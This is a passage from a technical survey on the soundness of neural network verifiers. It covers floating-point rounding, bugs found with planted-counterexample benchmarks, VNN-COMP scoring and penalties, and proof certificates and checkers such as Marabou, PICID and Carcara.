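Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding in the verifier. Floating-point weights are rational numbers, so a program can represent them exactly, but the numerators and denominators can grow very long during the calculation. Murray describes an earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues that used exact arithmetic to bound how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. A double-precision calculation that tracked its rounding errors took 19.5 seconds for the whole network and agreed to about ten significant digits.

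Jia and Rinard point out that an exact solver isn't enough, because the verifier must also compute the constraints exactly, including the pre-activation intervals. Exact mixed-integer solvers can use valid bounds without solving every linear program exactly. In *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, Steffy and Wolter (2013) compute these bounds by adjusting an approximate dual solution until it satisfies the dual constraints exactly. This was faster than solving the sequence of linear programs exactly, partly because the method reuses work between nodes of the search tree. A verifier can also leave exact arithmetic to a separate program that checks the finished proof, as a later section explains.

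Using a safety margin takes almost no extra time. For example, the verifier might prune only when the bound exceeds 10⁻⁴, or verify a region with ε = 0.1 and claim the result only for ε = 0.09999. This leaves a few more queries undecided. But Jia and Rinard stress that an arbitrary margin does not guarantee soundness, since large weights in the network could increase the error. To prove soundness, the verifier must show that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error for that network and region.

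### Bounds that miss the deployed network's output

These remedies can all make a bound sound for the exact network, but the deployed network may still behave differently. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that it can decrease in single precision, where the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A verifier could correctly prove that the exact function never decreases, and the program would still violate that property.

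Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output of the deployed program. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. For example, suppose a verifier with outward rounding computes the sum from the beginning of this section in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Every step is exact, so its interval is [1, 1]. If the deployed network computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, it gets 0, which lies outside the interval.

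A mismatch in precision has the same effect. Even if the verifier evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, in double precision it gets the interval [1, 1], while a single-precision network gets 0.

If the verifier and the network use the same order of operations and the same precision, the interval contains the network's output. Before rounding, the result of each operation lies between the limits that the verifier computed. The network can store those limits exactly, so rounding to the nearest number it can store can't move the result past them. The argument also holds if the network uses higher precision than the verifier, but not if it uses lower precision.

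Szász and colleagues also tested verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of summation, and found that all the verifiers were vulnerable. The networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks would cause false answers.

Murray's experiments used Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which works in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the certifier couldn't have caused any errors they found. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search found no certified test image that the single-precision network misclassified after a change within the standard limit. A separate search, using altered versions of test images that lay almost on the decision boundary, found counterexamples for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total size, which are far too small to matter in most applications.

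Murray then altered the networks' biases to amplify their rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images were still certified as robust. The search over unaltered test images now refuted 24 of these certificates at the standard limit. It refuted 204 for a similar classifier of clothing images and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, or 7.9% of that network's certificates. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed counterexamples.

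### Specifying how the network runs

The result of Szász and colleagues doesn't rule out practical soundness. If the precision, the order of every sum and the rounding rule are fixed, the deployed network is a definite function, and a verifier can model it. The proof is then valid only for that implementation. A new library version or a different graphics processor may change the order of operations, and some parallel programs can use a different order each time they run.

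The error formula given earlier holds for every order of addition, so the orders don't have to be checked separately. Checking them all would be impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. In the three-number example, the formula gives an error bound of about 6, so the interval is roughly [−5, 7] and includes both 0 and 1. However, this interval is much wider than it would be for a fixed order. The formula also doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which don't compute each output as an ordinary sum of products.

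Another solution is for the network to use integer arithmetic, in which addition gives the same answer in any order unless a value overflows. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, describe the exact integer operations of such a network as a mixed-integer linear program.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for floating-point hardware. If a layer's inputs are all multiples of s₀ and its weights are all multiples of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. However, the network must use these coarser values, and Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

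### Subtracting the network's rounding error

A verifier can also bound the difference between the deployed network's margin and the exact margin f(x). If f(x) ≥ L and this difference is at most E for every input in a node, the deployed margin is at least L − E throughout the node. A branch-and-bound verifier could therefore prove the property for the deployed network by pruning nodes only when L > E.

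Murray uses this idea in a faster but less general kind of certifier, which doesn't branch. It relies on a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that the exact margin changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. In exact arithmetic, a margin greater than Kε at one image proves the property for every input within distance ε. Rounding can make the output jump between two neighbouring inputs, so no useful Lipschitz constant exists for the deployed network itself. The certifier therefore requires

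deployed margin at the image − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image, so that the measured margin can be used to bound the exact one. E₂ bounds the error at every other input in the region, so that the result for exact arithmetic also applies to the deployed network.

The certifier computes these errors layer by layer. If the outputs of the previous layer are off by at most D, those of the next layer are off by at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the most the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and β covers the new rounding errors. D is zero at the input. The certifier also has to prove that no value overflows, because overflow invalidates the error model.

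The table compares this method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors and can also account for rounding in the network. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool proved robust. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Network | Murray, exact network | Murray, single precision | With extra measurements | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, single precision |
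|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The extra measurements come from running the network in double precision on the same image, which gives a tighter estimate of its rounding error. The last column favors GPUPoly because Murray's adapted version leaves out some of the single-precision rounding error. GPUPoly's original single-precision mode proved at most 0.02% on every network except the digit classifier.

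The networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method, but GPUPoly had an easier task because it only had to cover a box inside the region that Murray's certifier covered. Comparing each tool's own columns is more reliable, and shows how many certificates the tool loses when it accounts for single-precision rounding. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates. In half precision, which has 11 significant binary digits, neither proved anything on these networks.

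### Verifying the program that runs

Other verifiers model the deployed calculation more directly. FMIPVerify, for example, encodes floating-point execution as a mixed-integer program. According to Murray, its developers tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

Manino and colleagues instead used general software verifiers, which check C programs and can follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic. They tested eight tools on 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool answered 11% of the examples correctly and 3% incorrectly, so roughly one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh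 made little difference.

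## Programming errors and tests with known answers

A verifier must implement the formulas of the previous sections for every type of layer it supports. A wrong sign or index in this code can make its bounds unsound even in exact arithmetic. Developers usually test software by comparing its output with the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer to the hard queries that verifiers are built for. A false "verified" on such a query therefore goes unnoticed unless somebody finds a counterexample.

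### A perfect score that was wrong

For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team removed queries for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, as well as those that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove. It kept 100 queries for each of two networks. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou reported all of them as verified. Zhou and colleagues write that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

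The filtering made the benchmark difficult but also removed the queries most likely to expose a false proof. The competition still uses this benchmark, and the benchmark's description now includes a warning that it may not reveal soundness errors. The same team's CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps some queries with known counterexamples, around 18% of the total, as a check on unsound tools.

### Planted counterexamples

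Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to supply the missing answers. It has 26 small networks, including the four used to test deliberately broken verifiers in an earlier section. The networks have nine architectures, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else in the test regions. They then ran two strong attacks on the 260 regions with a planted counterexample, and kept the 206 in which neither attack found one. They also included 260 ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume that "verified" is always wrong.

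The planted errors occupy very small regions of the input space. On one pooling network, whose input boxes extend 0.5 from the centre in each coordinate, the nearest correctly classified input was on average about 0.00026 from the counterexample.

The tests covered α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two competition versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The table gives the number of false "verified" answers on the five networks where any occurred.

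| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN, neuron splits | α,β-CROWN, input splits | NeuralSAT, neuron splits | NeuralSAT, input splits | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
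| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers. PyRAT also proved none of the ordinary queries on the pooling networks, so its lack of false proofs on them is weak evidence that its pooling code is correct.

An unsound verifier can easily look strong on ordinary queries. Marabou 2023 reported every ordinary vision-transformer query as verified, and no other tool verified any. Without the planted counterexamples, Marabou would have appeared to be far ahead of the other tools.

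The developers of Marabou suspect an error in its interaction with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but nobody has established the exact cause.

### The average-pooling error

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The error was in how the library handled average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the distance from one window to the next, so the windows overlap when the stride is smaller than the kernel size. The library assumed that the two were equal, and when they weren't, it returned unsound bounds without warning.

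A small example shows how such an assumption can produce a false proof, although auto_LiRPA's actual code may have failed differently. Suppose average pooling is applied to four inputs, x₁ to x₄, with a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 1. The second window covers x₂ and x₃, so its average is p = (x₂ + x₃)/2. A program that assumes a stride of 2 would average x₃ and x₄ instead. Let the margin be 0.3 − p, let x₂ range from 0 to 1, and fix the other inputs at 0. The program then computes a lower bound of 0.3 and reports "verified", but the margin is −0.2 at x₂ = 1.

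Average pooling is a linear operation that needs no relaxation, so the error was in one of the library's simplest rules.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the error. With neuron splits, both tools gave false proofs for the same ten queries because they took their bounds from the same library. Agreement between verifiers is much weaker evidence that their results are correct when they share code.

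Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who corrected the rule. Both verifiers have adopted the corrected version.

### Queries with answers known in advance

A test designer can also use a mathematical fact to determine the correct answer to a query. One competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, starts from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. It turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer, by a construction much like Sälzer and Lange's in the first section. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer is known before any verifier runs.

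Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe VeriStress-GT, a framework that generates robustness queries together with an argument that the property holds. One of its constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value s plus two different constants, b and c, with b > c. ReLU never decreases, so

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0 for every s.

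The margin is the average of many such differences plus a positive constant Γ, so it is always at least Γ. The original two-neuron example is a query of this kind, with one pair, b = 0, c = −0.5 and Γ = 0.1. Its best bound at the root was −0.15.

Another construction pairs the neuron inputs

z₁ = w·x + b₁ and z₂ = −w·x + b₂, with b₁ + b₂ = 2γ.

The two pre-activations in each pair always sum to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. The margin is the minimum, over all pairs, of the larger ReLU output in each pair, so it is at least γ for every input. If γ is small, both neurons in a pair are unstable, and a method that bounds each output separately, such as interval arithmetic, allows both to be 0. With a limit of 600 seconds per query, PyRAT proved all 14 queries of this type, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2.

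The main test set has 225 queries, and the correct answer to every one is "verified". It can expose false counterexamples but not false proofs, because a program that always printed "verified" would be correct on every query. Several tools did report false counterexamples, many of which Troxell and colleagues attribute to numerical tolerances. In some of these queries, ε was 99.9% of the exact radius at which a counterexample first appears, which leaves very little room for numerical error.

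To look for the opposite mistake, they set ε above that radius, so that a counterexample had to exist. One widely used verifier, which they don't name, still reported "verified". It mishandled output conditions joined by "or" when simplifying a mixed-integer program before solving it.

Such conditions occur in almost every robustness query. The query file describes a counterexample, so for a classifier with ten labels it lists nine alternatives, one for each wrong label that could score at least as high as the correct one. A proof has to rule out all nine. If a program lost one alternative during simplification, it could report "verified" for an image to which the network assigns that wrong label. The developers have since corrected the error.

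Some of the 225 answers lack a complete proof. For 22 queries on polynomial networks, the framework checks that the decision boundary stays outside the input region by running a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss an intersection. Another 31 depend on a radius computed by a mixed-integer solver, which can be wrong by small amounts, as the previous section showed. When a verifier disagrees with the expected answer on one of these queries, the expected answer needs checking too.

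### How the competition settles disagreements

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect result. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the same scores for the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers don't know the correct answer to most queries, so a tool that reports a counterexample must supply a valid one. If it does, every tool that answered "verified" is wrong. Otherwise, the organisers accept the "verified" answers.

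With these scores, answering "verified" instead of "unknown" gains points on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. That chance can be much smaller than the chance of being wrong, because a wrong "verified" answer is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the main track in 2026, SobolBox, the sampling-based tool from the first section, received only two penalties and had 204 "verified" answers accepted, but the two penalties wiped out its score on the benchmark where they occurred.

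On the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 queries as verified, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received no penalty. Its answers may be correct, but as with Marabou's in 2023, the competition provides no evidence either way. Benchmark scores are relative to the best tool, so ACT's extra answers, correct or not, lowered the other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 out of 100.

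In 2026 the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that violated the query's conditions by a small tolerance. A query with no true counterexample could therefore have some that the competition accepted, so one tool could receive credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. According to Troxell and colleagues, the competition used a majority vote when verifiers disagreed because of numerical tolerances.

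Under the new rule, the reported input must lie exactly inside the input region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the result with the query:

| Output of the reference run | Points for the tool | Penalty for tools that answered "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the counterexample conditions exactly | 10 | yes |
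| Misses them by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| Misses them by more | −150 | no |

In the middle row, two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer count against a correct proof. The reference run is itself a floating-point calculation, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary could be classified differently on another system.

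### Reading the 2026 penalties

The competition report counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. A penalty can therefore mean either that a tool gave a false proof or that it claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalties | Benchmarks with most of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | sentence classification (661) |
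| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | image distortions (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no penalties in the main track.

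Agate's results show why the total is a poor measure of unsound bounds. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the main track. At least one of its penalties can't have been for a false proof, because no tool found a valid counterexample on that benchmark that could have contradicted a "verified" answer.

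The competition's version of SoundnessBench has 60 queries on two new networks.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 queries correctly, and its single penalty moved it from first place to second. The published totals don't show whether that penalty, or any of NeuralSAT's eight, was for a false proof. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the planted counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found at least three quarters of all the queries to have one. Counterexamples that stay hidden from one generation of tools may not stay hidden from the next, and Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks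 whenever a stronger attack appears.

Vibecheck's two developers wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second overall, with 1,947 proofs and no penalties. This record is good evidence against common errors, since other tools found counterexamples to more than a thousand of the competition's queries. It is much weaker evidence about the queries that only a few tools could settle.

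### Comparing bounds with real executions

A developer can also look for errors without knowing the answer to any query. Ladner and colleagues mention that ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks the results against its computed bounds. If a neuron's input falls outside its pre-activation interval by more than rounding can explain, the interval is wrong, whether or not the property holds. The same test works for the linear bounds on each activation function and for the final bound on the margin.

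Checking the hidden intervals can reveal an error sooner than checking the output. In the example whose margin has weight 3 on the second neuron, a bug might set the upper limit of x − 0.5 to 0.1 instead of 0.5. The value of x − 0.5 exceeds this limit for every x above 0.6, which is 20% of the input region, so checking the hidden intervals on 20 random inputs would miss the error only about 1% of the time. The false bound on the margin, −0.275, exceeds the true value only for x above 0.9375, so checking only the output on 20 random inputs would miss the error about half the time.

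Random inputs are much less effective in high dimensions. Suppose a first-layer neuron adds up 3,072 inputs, each of which can move by up to ε in either direction. Its value can rise by 3,072ε, but for uniformly random inputs the standard deviation is only 32ε. A bug that halved the upper bound would still leave that bound 48 standard deviations above the centre, so random sampling would almost never expose the bug. For a first-layer neuron, the test should use the corner of the box where the neuron's input is largest. For deeper neurons, the test can use gradient search to look for extreme values.

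The sampled inputs must also satisfy the splits of the node being checked. Cuts from pruned nodes, and intervals tightened with the condition f(x) ≤ 0, only have to hold for possible counterexamples, so other inputs may violate them even when the code is correct. The developer has to switch these features off during the test or check them only against known counterexamples.

Another method is to check the same property on two equivalent networks. ReLUSplitter, which supplied one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. It is meant to make queries harder, but the answer must stay the same. If a verifier proves the property for one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other, either the proof is wrong or rounding has made the two versions differ slightly.

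### Gaps in test coverage

A test can only reveal errors in code that it runs. No verifier gave a false proof on any of the fully connected networks or the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling in the original SoundnessBench. If Zhou and colleagues had left out average pooling, they would have missed the error in auto_LiRPA. The two networks in the 2026 competition version contain only linear layers, convolutions, ReLUs and reshaping operations, so a tool with the old pooling rule could pass that benchmark.

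Even when a test runs the faulty code, loose bounds elsewhere can hide the error, as in the experiments with deliberately broken verifiers. The networks in these tests are also small. Zhou and colleagues chose small ones partly because current verifiers time out on larger ones, and a run that times out can't reveal a false proof. A verifier could therefore pass every test described here and still have an error that appears only on a large network or after hours of search.

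Passing tests makes a verifier more trustworthy, but it doesn't establish that any particular "verified" answer is correct. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require each tool to supply a proof with every such answer, which would address this problem.

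## Certificates and machine-checked verifiers

If a verifier supplies a proof with every "verified" answer, as the competition organisers hope to require one day, users need to trust only the much smaller program that checks the proof. The alternative is to prove once, usually with a theorem prover, that a method or program never gives a false answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) explains that checking answers is often more practical, because a mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms and proving all of it correct would be close to infeasible. Checking answers helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are good reasons to trust its code.

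### A certificate for one leaf

The usual certificate for a leaf relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. It states that the system Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector λ satisfies

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

One direction is easy to prove. If some v satisfied the inequalities, then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. As Gokavarapu notes, a checker only has to test the three conditions on λ, so it needs multiplication and addition but no linear programming solver.

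In the two-neuron example, the leaf with z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 is empty. Its split constraints, x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0, add up to the contradiction 0.5 ≤ 0, so λ = (1, 1) is a certificate of infeasibility.

Most leaves do contain inputs, so their splits don't contradict each other. The certificate for such a leaf also uses the condition f ≤ 0, which every counterexample satisfies. Write y1 and y2 for the neurons' outputs, so that f = y1 − y2 + 0.1. Splitting the second neuron then gives a complete proof of the property:

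- If z2 ≤ 0, then y2 = 0 and f ≤ 0 becomes y1 + 0.1 ≤ 0. Adding −y1 ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0.
- If z2 ≥ 0, then y2 = x − 0.5 and f ≤ 0 becomes y1 − x + 0.6 ≤ 0. Adding x − y1 ≤ 0 gives 0.6 ≤ 0.

The added inequalities, y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ x, hold for any ReLU with input x. The certificate consists of one split, plus two multipliers for each leaf.

### Proof trees in Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each certificate is a copy of the search tree with a vector at each leaf.

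Marabou writes the linear constraints as equations AV = 0 with lower and upper bounds on each variable, so its vectors have a slightly different form. For any vector w, the combination wᵀAV must equal zero. The checker writes this combination as Σ cⱼvⱼ and computes the largest value the bounds allow, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the constraints contradict each other.

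For the empty leaf above, let t be a variable fixed at 0.5. The equations are x − z1 = 0 and x − z2 − t = 0. The vector w = (−1, 1) gives z1 − z2 − t, which is at most 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the checker accepts the vector. Reversing the signs gives z2 − z1 + t, which can be as large as 2 within the limits, so the checker rejects that vector. A bad vector can therefore leave the verifier without a certificate, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof.

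Marabou also tightens limits by applying ReLU rules, and combining linear equations can't justify these steps. For example, if y = ReLU(z), y ≤ 5 and z ≤ 7, then z ≤ 5. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, with a vector that proves the starting limit and the name of the ReLU rule that gives the new one. In the two-neuron example, the split x ≤ 0 implies z2 ≤ −0.5, so a lemma can set y2 to 0. The lemma holds at the node where Marabou derived it and at that node's descendants.

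The checker goes through the tree and confirms that:

1. every split covers both phases of a ReLU, and the tree contains both children;
2. every lemma follows from its vector and its ReLU rule, using only limits already established at that node;
3. the vector at every leaf proves a contradiction.

It doesn't need to know how the verifier chose its splits or found its vectors.

On the ACAS Xu networks, producing certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. But the certificates' proof trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Another format probably can't avoid this in every case, because if every true property had a certificate that was short and quick to check, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

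### Making certificates smaller

Large certificates soon became a practical problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB of memory, and it ran out of memory on 57 of them. For the queries it finished, the average certificate contained about 302,000 vectors. Each vector has one entry per equation, or about 600 entries for a network with 300 neurons, so storing an average certificate's vectors in full in double precision would take roughly 1.5 GB.

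Many of these vectors belong to lemmas that the final proof never uses. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the new method traces back from the leaf's vector to find the lemmas that supplied its bounds and the lemmas those depended on. It can delete the other lemmas once the search has finished with the part of the tree where they apply.

It also removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose a leaf's combination is at most −2, partly because a lemma lowered one variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the variable has coefficient 1, the combination is still at most −1 without the lemma, so the contradiction remains. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest contributions first and stops before the combination could reach zero.

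The table shows averages before and after minimisation, over queries that every version of the method solved. Verification times include queries with counterexamples, but checking times don't.

| Benchmark | Vectors | Verification time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| Control systems (CERSYVE) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 2.6 |
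| Digit classifier (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,852 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

On the digit classifier, checking a certificate had taken longer than finding it. Minimisation also let Marabou finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, removing unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107. Adding the second step made the certificates slightly smaller, but Marabou completed only 104 proofs within the limits.

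### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could itself contain programming errors and make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers could prove theorems about the same code they ran.

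*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reports a machine-checked proof that the core of this checker is correct. Moving the checker from C++ to Imandra required different data structures and substantial changes to the algorithm. The paper leaves open whether the whole implementation can be certified.

The certified checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on Marabou that writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard proof format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. Carcara, an independent program, then checks them in exact arithmetic. Unlike the certified checker, Carcara has not been formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other solvers use it too. Theorem provers such as Isabelle can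 also reconstruct Alethe proofs. Writing the longer format increased Marabou's average time on proved queries by 18% to 60%.

### Learning from a certificate

PICID also uses its certificates to speed up the search. It combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which tracks whether each neuron is on or off. When Marabou closes a leaf, PICID identifies the splits that the leaf's certificate vector relies on and forbids that combination in the rest of the search.

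In the two-neuron example, the contradiction 0.6 ≤ 0 at the leaf where both neurons are on uses the split on the second neuron. From the first neuron it needs only y1 ≥ x, which is true with or without a split. PICID can therefore learn from the certificate it already has that no counterexample has the second neuron on. BICCOS can reach the same conclusion, but it has to compute a new bound to justify dropping the first neuron's split.

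When both tools wrote Alethe certificates, PICID with this method was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on the queries that both proved. The next table shows what happened to PICID's "verified" answers when it ran without parallel workers. A gap is a step that PICID marked as unproved because its own check of the vector had failed.

| Benchmark | "Verified" answers | Accepted by Carcara | With a gap | Rejected | No certificate |
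|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control systems | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Digit classifiers | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the certificates were valid. That figure excludes the 54 queries that PICID settled during preprocessing, which doesn't produce certificates. If those queries are included, about 90% of the "verified" answers had a complete certificate.

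Certificates also exposed a mistake on one control-system query, where PICID returned "verified" although Marabou had found a counterexample. A gap in the certificate showed which part of the search might be wrong. A gap or a rejected certificate means that the answer needs to be rechecked, but it doesn't prove that the property is false.

### Certificates for bound propagation

Few verifiers produce certificates, and those that compute bounds on graphics processors have made less progress toward doing so than Marabou has. NeuralSAT, which uses bound propagation, can write out its search tree, but the checker must do most of the arithmetic at the leaves. This requires repeated calls to a mixed-integer solver that uses floating-point arithmetic and therefore has the weaknesses described in the section on rounding.

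Isac and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT's certificates for only one benchmark, ACAS Xu, where NeuralSAT proved 135 queries and PICID proved 95. NeuralSAT's checker confirmed 58 of the 135 proofs and ran out of time or memory on 22. The other 55 had no certificate. On the queries that all the tools proved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average and its checker took 731, while PICID took 226 and its checker, Carcara, took 114.

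Detailed certificates are possible in principle for bound propagation. The slopes and multipliers of a β-CROWN bound correspond to a solution of the dual linear program, so a checker could take the stored values and repeat the backward pass in exact arithmetic. The difficulty is the amount of work, because the lines in the relaxation depend on the intervals for the hidden neurons, and each interval needs a proof as well. If the verifier computes the intervals once at the root, all the nodes can share those proofs, but if it tightens them at every node, the certificate grows quickly. Cuts learned from pruned nodes would also need certificates, in an order that rules out circular reasoning.

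Proving the property on a smaller network could also make certificates smaller. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose merging neurons with similar output ranges. Suppose two neurons always output values between 0.3 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the smaller network can replace both neurons with the interval [0.1, 0.7].

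The certificate then has two parts: a proof of the property for the smaller network, and a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original. The verifier can search without recording anything and produce certificates only after it succeeds. The paper describes work in progress and has no experiments.

### Proving the relaxation rules once

Each query needs a new certificate, but a proof that the relaxation rules are sound has to be done only once. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that finds such proofs automatically. A developer writes each rule and the condition it must preserve in ConstraintFlow, a small language designed for this purpose. For DeepPoly, the condition is that each neuron's value lies between its lower and upper limits and between its lower and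 upper linear bounds.

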